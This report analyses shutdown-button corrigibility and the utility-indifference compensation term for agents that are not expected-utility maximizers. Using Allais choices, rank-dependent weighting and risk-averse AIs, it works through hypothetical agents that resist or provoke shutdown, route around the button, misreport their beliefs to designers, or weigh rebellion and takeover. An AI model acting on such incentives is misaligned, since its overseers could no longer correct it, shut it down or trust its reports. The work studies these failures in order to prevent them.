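# Utility indifference for agents that do not maximize expected utility

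## The compensation term and its assumption about risk

Utility indifference is a method of designing an artificial agent so that it is indifferent to whether its operators shut it down. The agent receives compensation if it is shut down, and the designers set the amount so that the agent values shutdown exactly as much as carrying on. Armstrong (2010) proposed the method in *Utility indifference* while at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. In his example, a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. If the AI cares about the explosion, it has to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but it has no reason to do so if it counts the explosion as no worse than success. The method appeals to designers because they can add the correction without understanding the AI's utility function,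 which may be far too complicated for them to follow.

The argument for the method assumes that the agent ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. People often do not choose this way, and an artificial agent might not either. How much of the method still works for such an agent depends on which steps of the argument rely on this assumption.

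### The shutdown button

The standard setting comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who wanted a small formal model of a system that cooperates with correction. Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action; the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which; then the agent takes a second action. The programmers have a normal utility function, U_N, which is their first attempt at writing down their goals and may contain mistakes. They also have a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards the agent for shutting down. (That second function is a large assumption, as Soares and his co-authors admit, since it is hard to define safe shutdown for an agent that has, say, half finished a building.)

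The shutdown problem is to combine U_N and U_S into one utility function that meets five conditions. The agent should shut down after the shutdown button is pressed. It should have no incentive to prevent a press, and no incentive to cause one. It should build successors and subsystems only if they obey the button too. Otherwise it should maximize U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions, using U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, fails because they have no common scale. Adding a constant to U_S doesn't change what U_S recommends on its own, but once U_S is combined with U_N, it changes how attractive the pressed branch (what the agent expects to follow a press) is relative to the unpressed branch. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give something up to make a press less likely if shutdown utility is below some level, and to make one more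 likely if it is above some level. The second failure may be worse, because an agent that strongly prefers the shutdown payoff and cannot reach the button itself could do deliberate harm to persuade the programmers to press it.

An example shows how large these incentives can be; it and its figures are original to this report and don't come from the papers. If the agent continues, it gets 100 or 0 with equal chance. If it shuts down, it gets only the compensation. For now, its utility equals the amount it gets. The press probability, q, is the agent's probability that somebody will press the button. With a compensation of 40, the agent's expected utility is 40q + 50(1 − q), or 50 − 10q. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.1 raises this from 45 to 49, so the agent would give up anything less than 4 to do it. With a compensation of 60, expected utility is 50 + 10q, so the agent would instead give up anything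 less than 4 to raise q from 0.5 to 0.9.

### The compensation and the derivation

Between 40 and 60 lies an amount at which the agent gains nothing either way. The compensation term, C, finds it in general:

C = E[U_N | unpressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

Here E[U_N | unpressed] is the normal utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and E[U_S | pressed] is the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. After a press, the agent receives U_S + C. The first part of C compensates the agent for what it loses by not continuing, which removes its motive to prevent a press. The second part subtracts the utility it would get from shutdown anyway, which removes its motive to cause a press. In the example, U_S is 0 and continuing has an expected utility of 50, so C is 50.

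A fixed compensation would soon be wrong. If the agent learned halfway through that continuing was certain to yield 100, a compensation of 50 would give it a strong reason to prevent a press. Soares and colleagues therefore let C depend on the agent's first action, and in longer problems on the whole history so far. But C does not depend on the second action, so after a press it adds the same amount to every option and the agent acts as it would under U_S alone.

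The proof of indifference takes four lines. The agent values its whole situation by weighting each branch by its probability:

V = q · E[U_S + C | pressed] + (1 − q) · E[U_N | unpressed]

Since C is a constant within the pressed branch, it comes out of the expectation:

V = q · (E[U_S | pressed] + C) + (1 − q) · E[U_N | unpressed]

Substituting the definition of C cancels the shutdown utility:

V = q · E[U_N | unpressed] + (1 − q) · E[U_N | unpressed]

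The two weights add up to one, which leaves

V = E[U_N | unpressed]

and q has disappeared. An action that changes the press probability and nothing else leaves V where it was. An action that also costs something in the unpressed branch lowers V, so the agent avoids it.

The algebra assumes that value is linear in probability. Its first line sets the value of the whole equal to q times the value of one branch plus (1 − q) times the value of the other. Each extra percentage point of press probability therefore moves the same amount of weight from one branch to the other, whatever the branches contain and however likely a press already was. The second line uses the same kind of averaging inside the pressed branch, where adding C to every outcome raises the average by exactly C. If an agent values prospects in some other way, either line may fail, and q may not cancel.

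Armstrong's original proof has the same step in different notation. He takes an event X and considers possible worlds that share a history up to X. He adjusts the utility of every world in which X happens by adding the average utility of the worlds in which it does not and subtracting the average utility of those in which it does. The two groups then have equal averages, and he multiplies each group's average by the group's probability and adds the results. He preferred X to be something like a quantum measurement, partly so that the agent could not shift the probability and partly to avoid a division by zero. If an agent is certain of a press, there are no worlds without a press to average over, so C is undefined.

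Later versions kept the subtraction but changed the two expectations. In the note *Indifference utility functions*, both are conditional on a press, and the agent receives the difference between what it would expect if the press failed to change its utility function and what it expects if the change goes through. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, simplified the idea to the difference between two expected values, one under the old reward and policy and one under the new, both by the agent's own valuation. The corrective rewards in Armstrong (2017), *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, also depend on the agent's estimates. In all of these versions, the compensation is a difference of expectations, so it works as intended only if the agent cares about expectations.

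### Lotteries and the four axioms

Decision theorists have worked out exactly which preferences over lotteries expected utility can describe. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. In the example, continuing is a lottery that gives 100 or 0, each with probability 0.5. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of p · u(x) over its outcomes, where u(x) is the utility of outcome x and p is its probability. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the lottery. For the agent in the example, the certainty equivalent of continuing is 50.

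John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic conditions in the 1940s. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as D, then A is at least as good as D.
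- Continuity: if B ranks between A and D, some mixture of A and D is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B if and only if a mixture of A with some third lottery is at least as good as a mixture of B with that same lottery in the same proportion.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, the agent acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The designers therefore had to choose the level of U_S carefully, because preferences about shutdown alone don't determine it.

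For the button, completeness and transitivity put both branches on one scale. Continuity rules out an outcome so good or so bad that no finite payment could offset a small chance of it. Independence is what makes q drop out. Suppose that the compensated pressed branch, P, is exactly as good as the unpressed branch, N. Mix each of them with N, giving the first ingredient a share q and N the remaining 1 − q. By independence the two mixtures are equally good. But the first mixture is the agent's actual situation, P with probability q and N otherwise, while the second is N mixed with itself, which is just N. So the agent's situation is as good as N at every value of q. (A weaker axiom, betweenness, is already enough for this step.)

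### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. The table gives the chance of each prize.

| Gamble | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 2A | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 2B | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Most people offered 1A or 1B take the certain million. When the choice is between 2A and 2B, most take 2B, because the chance of winning is low either way and 2B has the bigger prize.

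Each answer is reasonable on its own, but no utility function yields both. Preferring 1A means that u(1 million) exceeds 0.89 u(1 million) + 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(0). Subtracting 0.89 u(1 million) from both sides shows that 0.11 u(1 million) exceeds 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(0). Preferring 2B means that 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.90 u(0) exceeds 0.11 u(1 million) + 0.89 u(0). Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides shows that 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(0) exceeds 0.11 u(1 million), which contradicts the first result.

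The clash with independence is easier to see if one splits each gamble into an 89% share and an 11% share. In the first pair, the 89% share pays a million whichever gamble one takes, and in the second pair it pays nothing. The 11% share presents the same choice in both pairs, between a million for certain and a gamble with ten chances in eleven of five million and one in eleven of nothing. Independence requires the agent to ignore the shared 89%, which people who make the Allais choices do not do. Allais defended them by arguing that the parts of a gamble are not separable, since winning nothing is worse when one has turned down a sure million to risk it.

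Building risk aversion into the utility function is a common way to set risk attitudes aside, but it does not work for the Allais choices, because the contradiction above holds for every possible assignment of utilities. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) takes this approach when it defines a beneficial agent by the human's expected utility. It assumes that the utility function already includes any risk aversion, since someone who is risk averse about an amount may be risk neutral about its logarithm. That assumption is reasonable for a person who is risk averse only because each further unit is less valuable to them than the last.

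The branches in which the button is pressed and not pressed are parts of one gamble, just as the 89% and the 11% are in the Allais problem. An agent that values each part of a gamble in light of the others may find the two branches equally good when it considers each alone, and still care how likely each is. The argument depends on whether the agent would make choices like Allais's, not on whether those choices are a mistake or a defensible taste.

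### Equal numbers and indifferent behavior

"Indifference" has two meanings in this literature. In Armstrong's formal definition, a utility function is indifferent between two sets of worlds when their average utilities are equal. The operators want a statement about the agent's conduct, and Soares and colleagues give one when they describe what the compensation achieves. The agent will not give up any utility under U_N, "no matter how small" the amount, to raise or lower the probability of a press. Behavioral indifference here refers to this second meaning.

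For an expected-utility maximizer, the derivation shows that equal expected utilities lead to indifferent behavior. For other agents, this step needs a separate argument. In the running example, with the compensation at 50, the agent faces this lottery: 50 with probability q, 100 with probability (1 − q)/2, and 0 with probability (1 − q)/2. At q = 0.1, the agent gets 50 one time in ten and otherwise faces the coin toss between 100 and 0. At q = 0.9, it gets 50 nine times in ten. Both lotteries have an expected utility of 50, so an agent that considers only expected utility will not give anything up to swap one for the other. An agent that also considers other features of the lotteries may prefer one of them.

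Behavioral indifference is also a weak property. An agent that won't give up anything to change the probability of a button press won't give up anything to preserve it either, so a tiny gain from another source can lead it to disable the button. This is one of several defects that remain even when the agent maximizes expected utility, and it makes the exact definition of the compensation matter.

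### Two ways to set the amount

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked through the consequences in a series of small games. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a setting in which an AI system learns what a human wants from the human's behavior. In these games, the system has the right reward function with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.1. It automatically obeys a shutdown instruction, but only in one place, the button state, and there may be a path around it. If a faulty system escapes shutdown, the human loses 50 in one game out of twenty, an average loss of 2.5, while the most the human can gain is 2.

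One way to set the compensation is to make it equal to what the system would expect to receive by continuing from the button state. The system then has nothing to lose from an instruction that arrives there. But the system decides earlier whether to enter the button state, and the compensation does not offset any incentive to avoid it. In Carey's game, when a detour around the button state slightly lowers the system's payoff, the system enters the state and lets the human shut it down, and the human can get a positive expected payoff. If the detour instead slightly raises the system's payoff and the game is otherwise identical, the system takes it, and no policy gives the human a positive expected payoff. Such a gain is plausible because the system might find another use for the parts or computing power that the button takes up.

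Adding a detour to the running example shows the same thing (the arithmetic is again original to this report). Reaching the button state is worth 50 whatever the probability of a press, because continuing and the compensation both have an expected utility of 50. The agent therefore rejects a detour worth 49 but takes one worth 51, even though it would be indifferent to the button if it reached that state.

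The alternative is to compensate the system with the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether, including by taking a detour. If a detour is worth 51, the compensation is also 51, so the system values certain shutdown and escape equally. This removes the incentive to route around the button, but it leaves the options tied. Carey points out that if the designers keep the system exactly indifferent at every moment, the action it prefers is often undefined, and he leaves this problem unsolved. The system could break ties by deferring to the human, but then it would defer whenever its actions could affect the probability of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

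If the running example has no detour, the two rules give the same compensation. Continuing is then the only way to avoid shutdown, and its expected utility is 50 both before and after the agent reaches the button, so both rules set the compensation term to 50.

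## How much a risk-averse agent must be paid

Compensation of 50 is right for an agent whose utility equals the amount it gets, but many agents would accept much less in place of the coin toss between 100 and 0. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that AI companies should deliberately train AIs to be risk-averse in this way. In their opening example, such an AI prefers a certain $40 to a coin toss between $100 and nothing. If its designers promised it $50 on shutdown, it would want somebody to press the button.

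The right correction depends on why the agent is risk averse. Each additional unit of a resource may be worth less to it than the last, in which case it can still be maximizing expected utility. Or it may value every unit equally but give a chance of winning less weight than its probability, which is inconsistent with maximizing expected utility.

### Concave utility and weighted probabilities

The lecture notes *Risk* illustrate diminishing value with a lottery that pays £1000 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Its expected payoff is £200, but somebody might prefer £100 for certain. If £0, £100 and £1000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for this person, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.8, less than the utility of 1 from the certain £100, so taking the £100 maximizes expected utility. Economists call a utility function of this shape concave.

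This is a little odd as an account of risk aversion. According to the notes, someone who loves the thrill of a gamble could still value each extra penny less than the one before, and someone who values every penny equally could still avoid risk.

*Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* (Wakker 1994) takes the same view and works out the mathematics. Wakker wants utility to measure how good outcomes are apart from risk, so that economists can use the same measure for questions about welfare or taxation. A person's attitude to risk then needs a second component, which he models as a transformation of the probabilities. This matters for the shutdown button because programmers who write down a normal utility function are mostly stating how good various outcomes are, and they could get that right without knowing how the agent weighs chances.

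### The rank-dependent formula

The simplest way to weight probabilities is to apply a function w to the probability of each outcome separately, as Jagdish Handa proposed in 1977. But if w(p) = p², a coin toss between 100 and 99 is worth 25 + 24.75 = 49.75, so the agent would prefer a sure 60 even though the toss pays at least 99.

John Quiggin's solution, which he describes in Quiggin (2022), *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty in the emergence of generalized expected utility theory*, was to let the weight of an outcome depend on its rank as well as its probability. In his example, a worker's income is equally likely to be any amount between $20,000.01 and $21,000.00, and there is also a one-in-100,000 chance of a job paying $1 million a year. Each ordinary income is about as likely as the $1 million job, yet it seems reasonable to give the extreme outcome a different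 weight.

To apply the formula, list the outcomes from the best, x₁, to the worst, xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The value of the lottery is

V = Σ [w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)] · u(xᵢ)

The weighting function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The first term applies w to the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Subtracting the second term leaves the weight that xᵢ adds beyond the better outcomes. The weights sum to one, and if w(p) = p they equal the probabilities, so expected utility is a special case.

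In a lottery that pays 100, 50 or 0 with equal chance, w(p) = p² gives a weight of 1/9 to the 100, 3/9 to the 50 and 5/9 to the 0. The worst outcome gets five times the weight of the best, although the two are equally likely. With linear utility, the lottery is worth about 27.8, compared with an average payoff of 50. A fair toss between 100 and 99 is worth 99.25, which lies between the two payoffs, as it should.

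Menahem Yaari's 1987 version keeps utility linear, so all of the agent's risk aversion comes from w. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) gives his theorem in terms of an area, found by applying w to the chance of receiving more than each amount t and adding up the results over all amounts. For the coin toss between 100 and 0, that chance is one half at every amount from 0 to 100, so the area is 100 · w(0.5). Yaari replaced the independence axiom with a "dual" axiom, which combines the payoffs of two lotteries instead of their probabilities.

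The philosopher Lara Buchak reached the same structure by asking what rational people may care about. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive increase in utility, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Rearranging the sum gives the rank-dependent formula. Buchak defends the weighting function as a legitimate third element in rational choice, alongside the agent's beliefs and desires.

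Some versions of the theory would avoid the trouble described below. Quiggin recalls that his original axioms forced a probability of one half to have a weight of one half. An agent with linear utility would then value our coin toss at exactly 50. Later formulations dropped this restriction. Wakker, who helped to build the theory, considers sudden changes in weight its main weakness. In the lottery over 100, 50 and 0, raising the 50 to 99 leaves its weight at 3/9, but raising it past 100 cuts the weight to 1/9. He regards such changes as ad hoc, and as at best an approximation to how anyone decides.

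### Two agents that value continuing at 25

Two example agents illustrate how each kind of risk aversion affects the compensation. (Both agents and all figures for the running example are original to this report.) Agent A maximizes the expected square root of its resources. Agent B has linear utility and the weighting function w(p) = p².

For agent A, continuing has a utility of 0.5 · √100 + 0.5 · √0 = 5, the same as a certain payoff of 25. For agent B, continuing is worth w(0.5) · 100 = 25. Both agents therefore have a certainty equivalent of 25 and a risk premium of 25, which is the expected payoff of 50 minus the certainty equivalent. If shutdown pays 50, each agent would give up any amount less than 25 to be shut down rather than continue.

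Both agents value any lottery that pays 100 with probability p, and nothing otherwise, at exactly 100p². Designers who tested an agent only on such lotteries could not tell which of the two they had.

The designers would need to find out which agent they have, because the mistake is different in each case. With agent A, they have confused resources with utility. The compensation term C is an amount of utility. Agent A expects 5 units of utility from continuing, so if shutdown itself is worth nothing, C is 5, which takes 25 in resources to deliver. A payment of 50 equalizes expected resources across the branches, but it gives agent A a utility of about 7.07 if somebody presses the button and 5 if nobody does. Once the designers convert resources into utility, the usual proof applies, because agent A is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

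With agent B, there is nothing to convert. Its utility equals its resources, the expected utility of each branch is 50, and the compensation satisfies the formula exactly. Agent B wants the press anyway. The designers would have to replace the expectation in the formula with agent B's own valuation, which brings the payment down to 25 and makes the two branches equally good when agent B considers them one at a time. (That alone doesn't settle what happens when q changes, since agents with a weighting function of this shape tend to dislike mixtures of lotteries.)

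One might reply that agent B's utility function, like agent A's, is incomplete, because it leaves out Allais's point about turning down a safe alternative and winning nothing. The lecture notes *Risk* defend this reply, arguing that an outcome should include everything the agent cares about, even whether it came about through a risky choice. If outcomes are described that way, agent B could maximize expected utility.

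This is a reasonable way to account for risk, but the compensation still doesn't work. The proof of indifference holds the utility of each branch fixed while the press probability varies. If an outcome's utility depends on how risky the agent's whole situation was, it also depends on the press probability, and q no longer cancels.

### What the agent already owns

Agent A's calculation assumed that it started with nothing. Suppose instead that it holds resources W, which it keeps whether or not somebody presses the button. The payment that makes shutdown as good as continuing is then

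25 + ½ · √(W² + 100W) − ½W

The required payment rises quickly towards 50 as agent A gets richer, because a swing of 100 matters less to it and it comes closer to judging the coin toss by its average payoff. The table gives this payment for both agents and for a third agent with exponential utility.

| What the agent already has | Agent A | Agent B | Exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 25 | 25 |
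| 10 | 36.6 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 45.7 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 49.4 | 25 | 25 |
| A separate coin toss for 100 or 0 | 31.4 | 37.5 | 25 |

For agent A, a correct payment becomes wrong as soon as the agent earns something. If it starts with nothing and then earns 100, a payment of 25 becomes 20.7 too low, and the agent has a reason to prevent a press. The designers would have to track both its wealth and what it regards as its wealth, which is not obvious for an AI that runs as many copies. Agent B ignores wealth that it holds for certain, but an unrelated background gamble changes the payment it requires by half.

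The third agent has the utility function

u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx)

where a larger α means more risk aversion. An α of about 0.0244 gives the coin toss a certainty equivalent of 25, to match the other two. For any uncertain amount X, the certainty equivalent under this function is

−(1/α) · ln E[e^(−αX)]

If the agent already holds W, every term inside the expectation is multiplied by the same factor, e^(−αW). The logarithm turns that factor into an added W on both sides of the comparison, so W cancels. An independent background gamble cancels in the same way. Forethought emphasizes this property, which it says only exponential and risk-neutral agents have.

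Researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning use the same expression and call it the entropic criterion. For small α, it is roughly the average minus α/2 times the variance, so a larger α penalizes variance more. The researchers' agents apply it to return, the score that drives learning. Forethought's proposal instead concerns money, computing power and other resources that an AI could spend.

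### Paying an AI to cooperate

Forethought starts from the worry that an AI with bad goals has little to lose by rebelling, so developers should give it something to lose. It does not propose risk aversion as a fix for the shutdown button. Suppose that such an AI is risk neutral and believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperating the better option. Such an offer would be expensive and dangerous, and the AI would probably not believe it.

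Exponential utility changes the price because it has a ceiling. With α = 0.01 and amounts in dollars, no prize has a utility above 1, so a 50% chance of the universe has an expected utility of at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will honor a promised payment x, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day. In general, however large the prize for rebellion, it is enough to pay more than

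(1/α) · ln(P / (P − S))

where P is the AI's probability that it will be paid if it cooperates and S is its probability that a rebellion would succeed. A 90% trust in the developers would bring the price down to about $81. But no payment works if S is at least as large as P, and the proposal therefore has little to offer against an AI that is almost certain to win. Forethought puts its hopes in the weaker systems that are likely to come first, which could be paid to reveal their bad goals or to do safety research.

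Small payments are also enough to get a risk-averse AI to do individual tasks. If a verifiable task would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, the AI would do it for $1.99, while a risk-neutral AI would require almost 2% of the universe.

A range of values for α could work. With an α of 0.000001, the necessary payment is about $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which a developer might still find worthwhile for the labor of a superintelligent system. But an AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with near certainty than earn $394 with a probability of 51%.

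In the running example, a compensation of $50 would be too much for these AIs. At α = 0.01, the certainty equivalent of the coin toss is $37.99, which agrees with the $40 example, so $50 is about $12 too much. At α = 0.000001, the error is about an eighth of a cent. The AI with the smaller α is nearly risk neutral about small sums, but making it exactly indifferent would still require correcting that error.

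Overpaying is safe when the aim is to make an AI prefer cooperation. Forethought recommends paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs may turn out to deserve a wage. Shutdown compensation is meant to leave the AI indifferent, so overpaying is as much an error as underpaying. An AI with α = 0.01 would get a utility of about 0.98 from a $394 shutdown payment and about 0.32 from continuing with the coin toss, so it would have a strong motive to get itself shut down.

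### Objections to risk-averse AIs

Forethought considers the objections that an AI might save its wages to fund a rebellion and that an outsider might offer it more. It replies to the first that 10 cents a day adds little to the power of systems that will already be running companies and advising governments, and that a very risk-averse AI would hardly invest its savings. Its reply about outsiders is that an AI with α = 0.01 cares much more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If the AI thinks its developers have a 51% chance of paying $394 and an outsider has at most a 50% chance of paying anything, it will side with its developers even if the outsider offers the whole universe. This seems right, but it assumes that the AI will trust its developers more than anyone else for as long as the arrangement lasts.

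A harder objection is that a risk-averse AI might take over the world just to rule out very bad outcomes. Exponential utility is bounded above but not below. At α = 0.01, an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones would give up a near certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

The risk-averse AI cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it. Suppose the disaster has a 20% chance of happening if the AI cooperates and a 10% chance if it rebels. If cooperating also brings a 51% chance of a payment that the AI can spend on blue paperclips, the chance of a disaster with nothing to soften it is 9.8%. This is lower than the 10% chance from rebelling, so the AI still cooperates. Forethought concedes that this has limits. If an instruction raised a tiny risk of disaster a thousandfold, the AI would obey only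 if it were more than 99.9% sure of receiving and spending its payment if the disaster happened. The paper therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare without constraints.

Training a model to be risk averse might also give it the character of someone timid, unambitious or prone to regret, since models that learn one narrow habit sometimes change in unrelated ways. Forethought wants experiments on this, and acknowledges that a model trained on small gambles might not stay risk averse when the stakes are enormous. A reader worried that cautious AIs would never make the clumsy early attempts at rebellion that could serve as warning shots. Forethought answered that an AI that reveals its bad goals in exchange for payment would have a similar effect without the damage. That may be optimistic, since a paid confession is easier to dismiss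 than a failed attack.

Forethought grants that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks unwise, but sees nothing that would push even a clever AI to give up that preference. An agent with exponential utility satisfies all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss. Repetition would not change its choice either, because an agent with exponential utility that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole set, whereas many other risk-averse agents will refuse a gamble once but accept a long run of the same gamble.

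Rank-dependent agents violate the axioms, which is part of the paper's case for exponential utility over rank-dependent utility. For the shutdown button, the AIs it describes therefore belong in the same group as agent A. Their designers would have to calculate the compensation in utility rather than dollars, but the original proof would then apply to them unchanged.

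## Equal branches and the probability of the button press

A payment of 25 makes the pressed and unpressed branches equally good for agent B, which has linear utility and the weighting function w(p) = p². That would be enough if agent B already knew whether somebody would press the button. Usually it has to act while it is unsure, and it then faces a mixture of the two branches. It values the mixture at less than 25, although each branch alone is worth exactly 25. (All figures for the example agents are again original to this report.)

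### The value of the whole gamble

Agent B reduces the two stages to one lottery. It multiplies out the chances of the button and the coin toss, then values the list of final outcomes: 100 with probability (1 − q)/2, 25 with probability q, and 0 with probability (1 − q)/2. (An agent that folds back, valuing the last stage first, can reach a different answer.)

In the rank-dependent formula, the 100 has a weight of w((1 − q)/2), which is (1 − q)²/4. The chance of getting 25 or better is (1 + q)/2, so the weight of the 25 is

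(1 + q)²/4 − (1 − q)²/4 = q

The 0 adds nothing, and the value of the whole gamble is

V = 100 · (1 − q)²/4 + 25q = 25(1 − q + q²)

Agent A, which maximizes the expected square root of its resources, gets a utility of 5 in either branch, so its expected utility is 5q + 5(1 − q) = 5 for every q. The table gives both agents' certainty equivalents.

| Press probability | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
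| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 22.75 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 20.31 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 20.31 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 22.75 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |

A loss that agent B bears whatever happens lowers V by the same amount. At q = 0.5, the agent would therefore accept a loss of up to 6.25 to make the press either certain or impossible. If it can only change the probability slightly, it tries to lower it when q is below one half and raise it when q is above. Operators might see the agent avoid the button for months, then try to cause a press once one looked likely.

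Yaari's formula, which values a lottery as an area, shows that the dip in the middle does not depend on the particular payoffs. At q = 0.5, for example, the chance of receiving more than 10 is 1 in the pressed branch, 0.5 in the unpressed branch and 0.75 in the mixture. Squaring these gives 1, 0.25 and 0.5625. The mixture's 0.5625 is lower than 0.625, the average for the two branches. Since w curves upward, the same thing happens at every amount where the two branches differ, so the mixture is worth less than the average of the branches.

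A valuation is quasi-convex in mixtures if no mixture is worth more than the better of its parts. Wang and Wu (2022) worked out when this holds for a large family of valuations that includes agent B's, in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*. Among valuations that are areas of this kind, they found that only two sorts qualify. In the first, which includes agent B's, a mixture is never worth more than the average of its parts. The second is a special class built from the gaps between quantiles.

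### A payment that follows the press probability

The designers could try to fill in the dip by paying more. With a payment of c, anywhere between 0 and 100, agent B values the gamble at 25(1 − q)² + cq. Setting this equal to 25 and solving for c gives

c = 50 − 25q

This payment keeps agent B's value at 25 for every q. It is close to 50 when a press is unlikely, 37.5 when the chance is even, and 25 when a press is certain. The payment is larger for unlikely presses because a small q takes about q/2 off the weight of the 100, which lowers agent B's value by about 50q. The payment has a weight of only q, so it has to be about 50 to make up that loss.

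With an expected-utility maximizer, the designers don't need to know q, because it cancels. Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference makes a system obey shutdown instructions under several assumptions. Their requirement on the agent's beliefs about the instructions is mild, since the agent only has to give every possible instruction a nonzero probability. Agent B's compensation, however, depends on the exact value of q. The method already relies on what Carey calls the agent's "own estimation" of what continuing is worth. For agent B, the designers would also need its estimate of how likely its operators are to press the button.

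Suppose the designers measure q as 0.5 and fix the payment at 37.5. Agent B's expected value is then 25, but it can gain by changing q because the payment no longer changes with q. Making the press certain would bring it 37.5, so it would give up as much as 12.5 to do that. The payment has to change with every action that affects q, including actions the designers did not foresee.

Letting the agent report q gives it a reason to lie. If q is really 0.5 and agent B convinces its designers that it thinks a press is impossible, it gets 50 for a press instead of 37.5, and the gamble's value rises from 25 to 31.25. If q is really 0.9, the same lie raises the value by 20.25.

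Reading q directly from the agent's internals would prevent the lie, but the payment would still depend on when q is read. An operator walking over to the button might raise q from 0.1 to 0.99 in a few seconds, which would cut the payment from 47.5 to 25.25. If the payment depends on the agent's belief at the last moment, an agent that always foresees a press gets a payment of 25, and its prospects at q = 0.5 are worth only 18.75. An agent that stays ignorant gets a payment of 37.5, and its prospects are still worth 25. Agent B would therefore give up as much as 6.25 to avoid finding out what its operators are about to do, which seems a bad trait in a system that people are supposed to supervise.

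### Agents that prefer an uncertain button

An agent could also weight probabilities optimistically. With w(p) = √p and linear utility, continuing is worth 100 · √0.5, or about 70.7, so a payment of 70.7 makes the branches equal. At q = 0.5, the whole gamble is worth about 75.9, more than either branch. Its value peaks at about 76.5, at q ≈ 0.71.

This agent gains from uncertainty about whether the button will be pressed. If its operators had firmly decided either to press it or not to, the agent would give up as much as 5.8 to make them reconsider. Correcting the payment so that the branches are equal does not remove this incentive, for this agent or for agent B.

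Caution, as well as optimism, can make an agent like mixtures. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) studies agents that like a mixture of two equally good options at least as much as either option. It notes that an agent can have such preferences if it has several utility functions and cautiously goes by whichever gives the lowest value. Suppose a press is worth 60 by one utility function and 20 by the other, and continuing is worth 20 and 60. The agent values each branch at 20, but it values an even chance of either at 40, because both functions then give 40. Agents that dislike unknown probabilities often like mixtures too. Economists call a preference convex if it favors mixtures. This differs from the convexity of agent B's value function, which makes agent B dislike mixtures.

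A designer who knew only that an agent was cautious could not predict how it would try to influence the probability of the button press. Agent B is pessimistic and wants it settled whether the button will be pressed, while the agent with two utility functions is also cautious but wants this left uncertain.

### Betweenness

The method can avoid these problems under weaker assumptions than expected utility. In the 1980s, the economists Soo Hong Chew and Eddie Dekel replaced independence with a weaker axiom called betweenness. In Segal's version (*∀ or ∃ ?*, 2023), if lottery F is at least as good as lottery G, then every mixture of F and G is at least as good as G and no better than F. Independence implies betweenness, which can be shown by choosing G itself as the third lottery.

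Betweenness implies that if F and G are equally good, any mixture of them is equally good too, so the agent is neutral toward mixing. Some economists state the axiom only for lotteries that differ in value, requiring that if F is strictly better than G, every true mixture lies strictly between them. Akita (2024), in *A Simple Proof of the Representation Theorem for Betweenness Preferences*, shows that neutrality still follows if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Roughly, he replaces G with slightly worse lotteries that approach it. Each mixture of F with one of these lies between the two in value, so in the limit the mixture of F and G must be as good as F and G.

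For the shutdown button, the designers want an agent that is neutral toward mixing. If the payment makes the pressed and unpressed branches equally good, such an agent's whole situation is as good as either branch at every q. Agent B and the optimistic agent violate betweenness, and both have a reason to influence the probability that the button is pressed.

Segal assumes that an agent's preferences are continuous and that it prefers more money to less. He proves that betweenness then holds in full if every pair of equally good lotteries has at least one true mixture that is exactly as good as they are. So if such an agent violates betweenness anywhere, there is at least one pair of equally good lotteries with no equally good true mixture. If those two lotteries were its pressed and unpressed branches, the agent would have a stake in the button at every q between 0 and 1.

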